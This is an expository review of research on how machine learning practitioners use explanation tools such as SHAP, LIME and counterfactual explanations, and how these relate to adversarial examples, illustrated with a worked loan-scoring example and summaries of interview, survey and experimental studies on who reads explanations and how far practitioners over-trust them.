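# How machine learning practitioners use explanation and failure-discovery tools: what interviews and surveys show

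## Explanation tools, attacks and the ways their use is studied

Machine learning models help decide who gets a loan, which online posts stay up and how hospitals read scans. The people who build these models often cannot say why a model produced a particular output, because a modern neural network computes it from millions of learned numbers that individually have no obvious meaning. Two kinds of software help with this. Explanation tools give an account of why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. Failure-discovery tools help people find inputs on which the model goes wrong, sometimes by constructing those inputs.

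Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed, surveyed and watched practitioners, the people whose job is to build, test, secure or maintain machine learning systems, to learn how they use explanation and failure-discovery tools. Their studies bear on the claims that explanations serve mostly engineers inside the organisation, that people over-trust them, and that teams rarely connect them to any planned search for failures. Over-trust means relying on a tool's output more than its accuracy, or the user's understanding of it, warrants. Another question is whether attacking one's own model to learn from it has changed how anyone develops models. A single loan application can show how the main tools work and where they overlap.

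### One rejected applicant

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by taking their annual income in thousands of pounds, subtracting 10 for each open loan and adding 8 for each pet. The bank lends to applicants who score 33 or above. The numbers are invented, but the pets come from *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019), which uses them as an example of a detail that a loan officer would hardly check. An applicant with £30,000 a year, two open loans and one pet scores 30 − 20 + 8 = 18, and the bank turns her down.

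A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a common tool for this. To explain an applicant's score, SHAP divides the difference between that score and the model's average prediction among her features. If the model just adds up weighted features, and the features vary independently, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between her value for that feature and the average value.

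| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousand) | 30 | 40 | +1 | −10 |
| Open loans | 2 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Pets | 1 | 1 | +8 | 0 |

The average prediction is 40 − 10 + 8 = 38, and 38 − 10 − 10 + 0 gives her 18.

More complicated models need more work, since the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. SHAP software adds the features one at a time, records how far the expected prediction moves at each step, and averages those movements over every possible order. With M features, the score of feature i is

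φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only this one has all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the actual prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets a lower score. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice the software approximates the sum.

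LIME, the other common tool, switches parts of the input on and off, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. Its weighting is a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee point out that the resulting scores may not add up to the prediction.

This model adds 8 points per pet, which is absurd, but our applicant's attribution for pets is zero because she owns exactly as many pets as the average person, so the attribution does not reveal the problem. It is a local explanation, which concerns a single output. A global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour as a whole, would be more likely to reveal it.

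The table doesn't give the applicant anything to act on either. A counterfactual explanation would, because it describes a small change to an input that would have changed the model's decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. Its example was an applicant on £30,000 who would have got the loan on £45,000. The same is true of the applicant here, since £45,000 brings her score to exactly 33. The explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without any view of the model's internals. However, they describe only the current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time she earns £45,000.

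An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), a loan applicant claims two more pets than she owns. If our applicant does that, her score becomes 30 − 20 + 24 = 34 and the bank lends, though her finances haven't changed. Security studies call this an evasion attack because it manipulates the input to a finished model. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data instead. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks that change only the fields an applicant can alter.

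### The same search, two names

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, an interview study of organisations that use explanation tools, write the search for a counterfactual explanation as

minimise d(x, c) subject to f(x) ≠ f(c)

Here x is the original input, c the altered one, f the model and d a measure of distance between inputs. They remark that the formula for finding adversarial examples is the same. Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial image "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues later worked out conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent (*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, 2021).

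The formula has no term for honesty or for the purpose of the answer, so these can only enter through d or through extra limits on c. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. This favours answers that change few features and are therefore easy to grasp. Suppose the typical variation is £15,000 for income, one for loans and one for pets. Earning £15,000 more is then a change of size 1, paying off one loan and earning £5,000 more is 1.33, and getting two more pets is 2, so the search returns the first option.

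Ballet and colleagues weight each change by how much the feature matters to an expert who might check the form, so changes to fields that nobody examines count for little. They also require the result to be coherent, which rules out negative ages, for instance. If the number of pets gets a tenth of its previous weight, adding two pets counts as a change of only 0.2, and the search returns that change. With the same applicant and model, changing this one weight turns the search result from an explanation into an attack.

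Researchers usually distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks by purpose and plausibility. An attacker wants a change that escapes notice (Verma and colleagues, 2020, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*), whereas someone explaining a decision wants a change that the applicant could make and that resembles real cases. Wachter and colleagues insisted that the altered case come from a "possible world". This requirement matters for images, where imperceptible changes to pixels may flip a classifier's label. The altered image then satisfies the formula for a counterfactual but teaches the viewer nothing about what the classifier responds to. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from this problem.

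Neither criterion holds in every case. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply that adversarial images are possible inputs, since they have worked even after being printed and photographed. They also deny that attacks differ by spreading tiny changes over many features, because altering a single pixel can be enough. In their view the difference lies in what the features mean to people, who understand "income" but can make nothing of the redness of one pixel. That fits images well, but "number of pets" has a plain meaning and lying about it is still an attack. In lending, an attack may even need to be plausible. Itzhakev and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, point out that an inflated income has to agree with the other figures on the form to look legitimate.

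Freiesleben drops purpose from the definition, because someone may want a counterfactual explanation in order to cheat. His main test is whether the model is wrong, since it must misjudge an adversarial example but may judge a counterfactual correctly. He also requires a counterfactual to be the closest input that changes the model's output, while an adversarial example need only be close. A model that never errs would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because for any rejected applicant there would be a nearest applicant whom it rightly accepts.

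That is probably the clearest distinction in theory, but it is hard to apply to loans, where nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Purpose is still the more practical criterion for research on practitioners, because researchers can at least ask people why they ran the search, which they can't tell from the name of the tool.

### Debugging, planned searches and attacks

Debugging means finding the cause of a known error. For example, if a loan officer complains that the model rejected a customer who could obviously repay, an engineer might check the SHAP values to see which field lowered the customer's score.

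Systematic failure discovery is a planned search of a defined range of inputs for errors that nobody has reported yet. The engineer might divide past borrowers into slices, which are groups that share a property such as being self-employed or owning three or more pets, and measure the model's errors on each slice. With this model, borrowers with three or more pets would presumably stand out for unpaid loans. Debugging would take much longer to find this error, because people who got a loan thanks to their pets have no reason to complain.

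Attack-based diagnosis means constructing adversarial inputs to learn what a model relies on and where it fails, rather than to defend it against an attacker. For example, the engineer could run the search from the previous section on a thousand rejected applicants and count how often each field is the one that reverses the decision with the smallest change. If she ran the same search to estimate how much fraud the bank should expect, it would be security work. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave before others do, can serve either purpose.

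These uses are not always easy to separate in practice. Bhatt and colleagues describe a company whose quality assurance team checks a model that labels forum posts as positive or negative. The team takes posts that the model has mislabelled and looks for the smallest change that would produce the right label. Engineers rank the words by how strongly each one affects the model's confidence, then alter the top-ranked words until the label changes. The method comes from the literature on attacks, but its output resembles a counterfactual explanation. Because the team already knows about the error, this use is best described as debugging. If the team ran the same code over all its posts to find words that regularly cause the model to make errors, that would be attack-based diagnosis. An engineer might in good faith use the same word for both.

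### What each kind of study can show

That looseness of language matters most in interviews, where the evidence is what people say. Interviews in this field are usually semi-structured, meaning that interviewers prepare questions but are free to follow up. Bhatt and colleagues asked, for example, whether an organisation uses explanations, of which type, and for what audience. Interviews are good for learning people's reasons and for finding odd cases, like the forum posts, that no one would have thought to list on a form. But an engineer may describe the official procedure instead of what actually happened, and an employer may not want its failures discussed. Samples are also small and often recruited through contacts. Most of the organisations in the 2020 deployment interviews belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice for AI, so they may have been more likely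 than others to care about explanation. Thirty or so interviews can establish that a practice exists, but they give little evidence of how common it is.

Researchers use questionnaires, with the same fixed questions for everyone, to find out how many people give a particular answer. The percentages describe practitioners in general only if the respondents resemble them, which is doubtful when they are volunteers from a mailing list. Researchers also can't ask respondents what they meant. Someone who used SHAP once and someone who uses it daily can both tick "We use explanations for debugging".

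Contextual inquiry shows more directly what people do. Researchers watch practitioners carry out realistic work and question them as they go. They can see an engineer glance at a chart for five seconds and accept the first interpretation that fits it, which she would be unlikely to report in an interview. This takes hours per participant, and people may take more care than usual while someone is watching. It also lacks a comparison without the tool, so if the engineer discovers the fault with the pets while SHAP is on her screen, researchers can't tell whether she would have discovered it anyway.

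To learn what effect a tool has, researchers need a controlled user experiment. They randomly assign participants to do the same task with or without the tool, then compare the results. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend this design for explanation research and sketch a version for debugging. Researchers first agree on why a model made each mistake in a set. Participants then try to identify the reasons, some with an explanation and some without. Both groups see the model's output, so any difference beyond chance comes from the explanation. Where it makes sense, Davis and colleagues would also like to measure how people perform without the model and how the model performs without people. If the model alone does better than every combination, the explanation may be irrelevant even if it helped participants.

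Such experiments give clear results, but under artificial conditions. Somebody already knows the right answers, the task takes about an hour, and the participants may not build models for a living. A tool that helps in the laboratory can go unused at work. Davis and colleagues hold that finding no significant difference refutes the claim that an explanation is useful. That seems too strong for a small study, which could easily miss a modest benefit.

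The choice of method matters especially for studying over-trust. Davis and colleagues object to judging explanations by how much trust people report, because a persuasive design can raise reported trust without improving anyone's performance on the task. Interviews have a related weakness, because people who rely too heavily on a tool generally do not know it and so cannot mention it. Researchers can establish over-trust most directly by choosing cases where they know the tool or the model is wrong and checking whether people follow it.

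## Who uses explanations inside organisations, and for what

The claim that explanations mostly serve engineers goes back to the 2020 deployment interviews by Bhatt and colleagues with about fifty people in about thirty organisations. They found that engineers read most explanations and that the people a model makes decisions about hardly ever see one. Interviews from 2025 and 2026 largely support the finding that those people hardly ever see explanations. Whether engineers are the main readers depends on the industry, because banks also explain their models to risk teams and regulators, and some newsrooms explain theirs to editors.

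### The 2020 deployment interviews

The findings on actual use, including who reads explanations, rest on about thirty of the fifty people interviewed. They came from about twenty organisations, most of which were members of the Partnership on AI. Around a third were executives, around half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led the other twenty or so interviews, all with data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. These data scientists described what they would want from such tools, such as help with debugging.

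In this second group the most common readers were machine learning engineers, a label that here includes data scientists and researchers. Domain experts, who know the field but don't build the models, came next. Bhatt and colleagues give no totals for the whole group, but they list eight uses:

| Reader | What the model does | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution |
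| Risk analysts | Assesses insurance risk | Feature attribution |
| Content moderators | Flags malicious reviews | Feature attribution |
| Engineers | Helps distribute cash | Feature attribution |
| Engineers | Detects smiles | Feature attribution |
| Quality assurance engineers | Labels posts as positive or negative | Feature attribution |
| Engineers | Supports access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanation |
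| Quality assurance engineers | Detects objects in images | Adversarial example |

Engineers read the explanations in five of the listed cases and domain experts in three. None of the readers is a person the model made a decision about, such as a loan applicant, a policyholder or someone whose review was deleted.

The table contains no end users only if the term means the people whom a decision affects. Bhatt and colleagues use it that way in much of the paper, but they define an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it. Under that definition, loan officers and content moderators would count, and the table would look much less one-sided. It is safer to say that people outside the organisation don't get the explanations.

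In one of the finance cases, an anonymous company, "Organization A", helps financial institutions explain their credit models. Data scientists at the institution train a model, risk analysts stress-test it, and the staff who will use it review its outputs. Organization A then computes Shapley values, the scores that SHAP approximates. Before launch, the analysts review these scores to see whether the model relies on the features a person would use for the same task. Customer support staff can also use the scores, for instance to tell an applicant that age accounted for 55% of the decision. Applicants do not see the explanation itself, although the company hopes to offer it to them eventually.

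The analysts use explanations here as a sanity check before release. Bhatt and colleagues use that phrase often, but in their abstract they write that engineers use explanations to debug the model, which is a different activity. Engineers were debugging when they used heatmaps to work out why a smile detector had reported smiles that weren't there. In a sanity check, nobody has reported an error, and the reviewer only asks whether the explanation looks reasonable. The loan model from the previous section, which gave weight to applicants' pets, could pass such a check if the reviewer happened to look at applicants with an average number of pets. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no faults. Bhatt and colleagues do not say how many organisations ran sanity checks and how many debugged.

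### Why applicants and customers don't see them

According to the interviewees, organisations generally treat domain experts' judgement as correct, and explanations often conflict with it. Some organisations therefore have an expert vet explanations before any user sees them. Some of the conflict comes from spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data that have no causal basis. For example, a detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer can use such an explanation to try to fix the model, but a customer would learn only that the company's model relies on the wrong features.

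Speed is another obstacle. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a given prediction. The calculation took too long to offer to customers. When the insurer did run it, the results had a problem that faster computation would not have fixed. Many of the influential examples were outliers, drivers so unusual that they affected everybody's price, so a customer who asked why her premium had gone up would have been shown drivers nothing like her.

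Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because an explanation can reveal information about the model or the people in its training data. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations lacked a way to decide why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said that senior staff promoted explanations heavily, and in some places they became a formality.

The reasons practitioners gave are mostly technical. A company might also keep explanations internal because they invite complaints, but that is awkward to admit to an interviewer from a body that promotes good practice. News engineers gave this reason quite openly in 2026.

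### How far the 2020 finding holds

The Fiddler Labs interviews deserve some caution because the company sells explanation software and has an interest in finding teams that need it. That interest can't have distorted the finding about readers, since those teams had no explanations to read. The other interviews were not wholly independent of the field either, because one of the eight uses relies on a method that two of the paper's authors had helped to develop.

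The study covers only local explanations, which Bhatt and colleagues chose partly because they are usually the most relevant kind for end users. If anything, this choice should have turned up more explanations for the public, so it makes the finding a little stronger. No interviewee reported deploying global explanations, though some had studied them in research. The focus on explanation tools probably misses other kinds of explaining, such as when a bank explains a simple model to an auditor without needing a tool.

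The table is the weakest part of the evidence. It lists only "some of" the uses that came up, and the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen, so five out of eight is not an estimate of any wider proportion. About half the interviewees were scientists or engineers, who know their own uses of explanations best, so the interviews may over-represent those uses. Bhatt and colleagues use the word "overwhelmingly" for the share of explanations that engineers read, but this is their summary of the conversations, and they give no figure for it.

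### Builders, breakers and consumers

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for an average of 52 minutes each. They distinguish three roles, and one person can have more than one. Model builders develop a model and connect it to the company's data. Model breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, know enough about the subject, the product or the law to notice when the model is wrong. Model consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, act on the output.

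Model builders start explaining before they have a model. In finance, they review the candidate features with business analysts, and some write a paper with the auditors explaining what each feature means and why using it is lawful. Once they have a prototype, they examine individual cases, rank the features by importance and compare versions of the model. One consultant found that the top-ranked features were usually banal, and that a client might learn something from the fifth or sixth. After release, builders try to find the source of faults, which may be in the data pipeline rather than the model.

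Builders also use explanations to win over colleagues. Many interviewees told Hong and colleagues that persuading others to trust a model often took priority over satisfying themselves. A data scientist in finance said that giving internal auditors plots and other material gradually earned their trust, and that his team then had more freedom in the kinds of model it could use. This is a sensible use of explanations, but an explanation that persuades colleagues could still be poor at revealing a model's faults.

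Bank representatives must be able to tell customers why the bank refused them a loan, and they would also like to grant more loans. The head of AI at one bank said that representatives therefore look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. Counterfactual explanations have the same purpose, but they are usually meant for the applicant rather than for bank staff.

Hong and colleagues describe a lot of explaining to people who don't build models, while Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations were used mostly by engineers. Both can be right, because the studies differed in whom they recruited and what they counted. Hong and colleagues recruited people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate a model's results to others, which favours people who talk to other departments. They also count meetings and the choice of features as interpretability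 work, whereas Bhatt and colleagues asked about specific techniques. Of Hong and colleagues' 22 interviewees, 17 called themselves data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the study's account of what bank representatives want largely reflects the beliefs of people who build models.

### Finance and health care

In regulated finance, some of the people who read explanations can stop a model from being used. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026, preprint) draws on interviews with twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025. One said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without it would not get approval. An interviewee from a market with weaker regulation was hardly ever asked how a model works. Regulation seems to create much of the audience for explanations, though the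 sample leans towards Europe, where the rules are strict.

The output of a standard tool rarely suits these readers as it stands. One interviewee had worked on a credit model that drew on unusual data such as app logins and cash machine use. Nobody on the business side could follow the team's SHAP plots, because they were used to regression coefficients, which give one fixed weight per variable. The interviewee eventually sorted the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect. Another interviewee used a language model to explain Shapley values in plain words, and a third stressed that somebody has to keep checking such results manually.

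In cases like these, an engineer reads the tool's output first and then makes a second explanation for someone else. Survey respondents asked who looks at SHAP plots would name engineers, but if asked whom the explanation was for, they might name the credit department. This difference between questions probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. If the engineer misreads the plot, the mistake can also pass to people who never see the original.

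The level of detail also depends on the reader. The consultant described a system in which the person at the end of the process gets something like "no, because your balance is too low", while developers and auditors who trace the decision back get a more technical account. An outsider could use a plain reason like that, but it is very different from a feature attribution, and it doesn't rule out that the model also relies on pets.

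The evidence for health care is older. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) is based on half-hour interviews with 26 practitioners in health care and policy, 14 of whom were both doctors and researchers. These doctors used explanation methods themselves to understand models that diagnose illnesses ranging from diabetes to rare cancers. Clinicians can therefore be direct readers of explanations, but the study can't be used to estimate how many are, because it recruited people who regularly used such methods, and doctors who also do research are not typical.

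The model builders Hong and colleagues interviewed found that doctors were demanding users of explanations. A data scientist working on hospital models said doctors had named five things they always look at and wanted to see them with every prediction. A list of the ten most important features was not much use to them if they couldn't act on any of it. At another organisation, the doctor reads the case before seeing the model's recommendation, so that the model doesn't bias the first reading.

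### Newsrooms without explanation tools

News recommendation has lower stakes than medicine or lending. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 interviews with engineers, data scientists and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the LA Times. None of the organisations reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose.

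They had other ways of understanding their systems. Three had internal dashboards that helped engineers discuss the recommendations with editors. One interviewee said that custom visualisations were very helpful for spotting inappropriate pairings of articles, and recalled a recommender that had linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, a pairing the editors thought might be inappropriate. Engineers debugged mostly by hand, checking what the model recommended to a few users or looking at what similar users had read. One team rescaled all its scores to between 0 and 1 so that other technical staff could tell a high score from a low one.

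Organisations may use slightly more explainability tools than the interviewees reported. Five of the 15 interviewees worked in product teams, and one of these five, when asked whether engineers used feature attribution for debugging, answered that "they probably use everything". Kareem and colleagues conclude that explainability tools mainly support internal debugging, in line with the 2020 findings, but this is hard to reconcile with the nine organisations that reported using none. The interviews do support the claim that organisations give most explanations to their own staff and very few to the public.

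The reasons for not giving the public explanations differ from those of 2020. A data scientist whose team discusses explanations for readers about twice a year said the techniques exist, but explanations would benefit few users and wouldn't set the business apart. At another organisation, only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. A product owner saw no point in giving readers a reason to complain: "don't poke the bear". Other interviewees were open to trying explanations later, and one organisation already showed generic labels. This difference doesn't show a change since 2020, because an insurer that can't compute an explanation has a different problem from a newspaper that sees no demand for one.

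### Whether engineers are still the main readers

Where teams use explanation tools, the main readers are probably the people who build the models, but nobody has counted readers in a representative sample. Many teams may not use the tools in production. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners about quality in general, and only one reported using explanation techniques in a live system. Four said that it was hard to explain predictions to people without machine learning knowledge, because the tools' output needs interpreting. The study was not looking for users of explanations, so its sample may be closer to ordinary practice than those of the other studies. However, the figure leaves out teams that use the tools only during development, which is where the 2020 interviews found most of the use.

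In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and asked each about a recent project. Respondents could choose several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations, but the sample includes researchers, who seldom have a regulator to satisfy, so the low number is weak evidence about finance. Understanding data and debugging are mostly tasks for people who build models. The survey option on trust does not specify whose trust respondents wanted to increase. Fifteen of the 34 had found it difficult to explain results to end users, so presumably a fair number had tried to do so.

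Engineers are the main readers of explanations, but they are not necessarily satisfied with them. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024, most of them data scientists, engineers or academic researchers who work with language models and similar systems. Eleven of the 15 (73%) reported low satisfaction with current explanation methods. The findings also suggest that explanations need to be tailored to different groups of readers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) claims that the field still concentrates on data scientists, but this describes the field's focus and does not measure who uses explanations.

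According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a literature review, domain experts rely more on global explanations, because they can often judge a single case from the raw data and would rather know how the model works overall. Nobody in the 2020 interviews had deployed a global explanation. The preference the review describes could explain why the business team could work with regression coefficients, which describe the whole model, but not with SHAP plots. Familiarity with coefficients would explain it equally well.

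## Over-trust in explanation tools

Studies from 2020 to 2026 suggest that many practitioners accept explanations they don't understand, and that ready-made plots can leave them understanding a model less well than if they had written their own code. It is much less certain how often this happens with models that practitioners built themselves and know well.

### Reliance with and without good reason

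People over-trust a tool when they rely on it more than their understanding of it warrants, even if its output is accurate. For example, the rejected loan applicant's SHAP score of zero for pets is correct, but an engineer who concludes from it that the model ignores pets is over-trusting SHAP. The score supports the narrower conclusion that pets did not set this applicant apart from the average one.

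Researchers who study automation call over-use of a tool "misuse" and under-use "disuse". Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) adopt both terms in *Interpreting Interpretability* and attribute the misuse they observed to over-trust. Misuse can have other causes, though. A team that doesn't trust a SHAP plot might still show it to auditors because it looks impressive.

To show over-trust, a study has to measure what people conclude or do because of an explanation, and whether they had good reason to. Self-reported trust measures neither of these. In the 2020 study, participants' average score on a trust questionnaire was 3.70 before they used the tools and 3.90 afterwards, in sessions where they missed most of the planted faults.

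### Eleven data scientists and a faulty dataset

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about the problems they regularly run into. They then built these problems into a task that uses the Adult Income dataset, which contains US census records from 1994. The model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

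Eleven data scientists did the task as a contextual inquiry. Each received a notebook with the data, a finished model, explanations and ten questions, plus a printed tutorial. Six worked with a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature, so its plots show the model itself. The other five had SHAP plots of a more complex model made of decision trees. Both models were right about 90% of the time.

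| Problem | What participants faced | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Data that change over time | A question on whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Duplicates | Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary bins | Weekly hours grouped into four bands | 3 |
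| Debugging from few cases | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding a problem, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. They rated their own understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The two high counts are weak evidence that the tools helped. Participants needed only common sense to doubt that a model from 1994 would still work, and in the debugging question they got credit for realising that 20 cases were too few. The eleven participants had to notice the other four problems in the data, and they did so 11 times out of a possible 44, although the questions pointed them to the right features.

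The missing ages show how an accurate explanation can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the data cover 10,000 people, including 2,500 high earners. Of the 250 people who are really 38, 70 (28%) are high earners. The researchers then replace the ages of 250 high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset. About seven of them were already 38, so 493 people are now recorded as 38, and 313 of them (63%) are high earners. The share of high earners among people recorded as 37 falls slightly, because some high earners aged 37 are now recorded as 38.

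A model that learns from these records will predict high incomes at 38, and both tools will show a spike there. The spike describes the model correctly, but it is absurd as a description of how people's earnings develop. A practitioner who wondered about it might remember that data scientists often fill in missing values with the average. Four of the 11 raised some doubt. One who didn't said: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP and gave the maximum confidence rating. The test used the same faulty records, so its agreement with SHAP was not a good reason for confidence.

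Several participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said they did not fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular package showed them for a reason. Two participants under-used the tools instead. One stopped trusting SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores.

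### The survey with scrambled explanations

In the second part of the 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real explanations. The other half saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared as the most important and vice versa.

People who saw the scrambled explanations were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as people who saw the real ones, but they had less confidence in the model. Kaur and colleagues find this reassuring because it means that people looked at what the plots showed and were not persuaded just by having them. But both groups were shown the same model. Those who saw the scrambled explanations apparently sensed that something was wrong, but trusted the explanations too much and blamed the model instead.

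The researchers also asked participants what the axes of the plots represented. One axis always showed a score, such as the SHAP value, and participants had to explain what that score was to answer correctly.

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | Single feature | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
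| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Many in the last group thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income class. Some of these failures may be due to a high standard of precision, since an engineer can use a ranking of features sensibly without being able to define a Shapley value. But that standard doesn't explain why people confused a feature's contribution with the prediction.

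About two thirds of respondents rated the model highly for readiness to deploy, whether or not their explanations were scrambled. This is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because many of them based their ratings on intuition or the performance figures. One said he would deploy the model and see if it worked, since the numbers seemed good. People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They also had less confidence in the models and explanations, but these correlations were small (−0.27 and −0.17).

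### A comparison with people who had no ready-made plots

Neither part of the 2020 study had a group without explanations. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included one. It randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five versions of a similar task on the same census data and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Two groups had static plots, one from an interpretable model and the other from SHAP. Two more had interactive dashboards, which let users edit a person's details and watch the prediction change. The control group had a model, some links and some code fragments, and had to produce any plots themselves.

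| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Correct | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Interpretable model | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Google dashboard | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The control group took over four times as long and scored about 17 percentage points higher. They took longer partly because they had to write code that the others didn't need. The difference in accuracy is harder to attribute to the study's design. The control group used twice as many hints as the people with static plots, and one hint explained the prediction in question, but the dashboard users took at least as many hints and did no better than the people with static plots.

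People in the control group could still compute feature importance or install an explanation package, and some did. The experiment therefore compares explanations that people had to look for with explanations they were given. It gives no reason to think that practitioners would be better off if SHAP did not exist.

Kaur and colleagues explain the result with bounded rationality, the theory that people have limited time and attention and so settle for an answer that seems good enough, which they call satisficing. To detect satisficing, they wrote some wrong options that would look right to someone glancing at the plot. In one question, participants saw how each feature had affected one person's prediction and had to say what the model had predicted. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. A low income was a tempting wrong answer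 because the intercept, the model's starting value before it considers any features, was strongly negative.

The counts in the paper only partly support this account. Combined with the accuracy figures, they imply that people with plots from the interpretable model chose a plausible wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% in the control group, as satisficing would predict. With SHAP the share was 38%, hardly more than in the control group. But the share of answers that were wrong and not designed to look plausible rose sharply, from 6% in the control group to 19% with SHAP. Some SHAP users may simply have been confused, as the difficulty with the axes in 2020 suggests.

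The dashboards were meant to make people think harder, and they did demand more effort. But participants described them as stressful and burdensome, and some used them only to confirm what they already believed. People who had spent more hours with explanation tools chose the visually tempting answer somewhat less often, but they were no less likely overall to satisfice (settle for an answer that seemed good enough).

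In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate, whereas the 2020 survey found a clear positive correlation between confidence and accuracy. The results probably conflict because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. The 2020 questions that had right answers were about reading the plots, for example which feature came third, and people seem to know whether they can do that. The 2024 questions required people to draw conclusions about the data and the model from the plots, and a clear plot may make people more confident in those conclusions even when they are wrong.

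### Novices and experts in 2026

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether over-trust fades with skill. The researchers observed 12 experts and 11 novices who used SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers and then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, but the novices were the ones who relied too heavily on SHAP.

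Many of the questions were about SHAP output, which helps explain this result. Participants had to pick out the most important features from a summary plot, for instance, or tell one type of plot from another. Novices spent a larger part of the session on the tutorial than experts did (12.1% against 8.7%), examined every plot and went back to the plots before answering. Experts read one representative plot, skimmed the similar ones and relied on what they already believed about the data. Someone who accepts everything in a plot will do well on questions that the plot answers correctly. The same habit is dangerous when the plot reflects a fault in the data, as with the 38-year-olds, but the 2026 study planted no such faults. It therefore shows how much the novices relied on SHAP more clearly than it shows that this reliance was a mistake.

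There are still some signs of unwarranted reliance. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely than women to survive the sinking of the Titanic, when in fact women were more likely to survive, and then took the explanation for a single passenger as confirmation.

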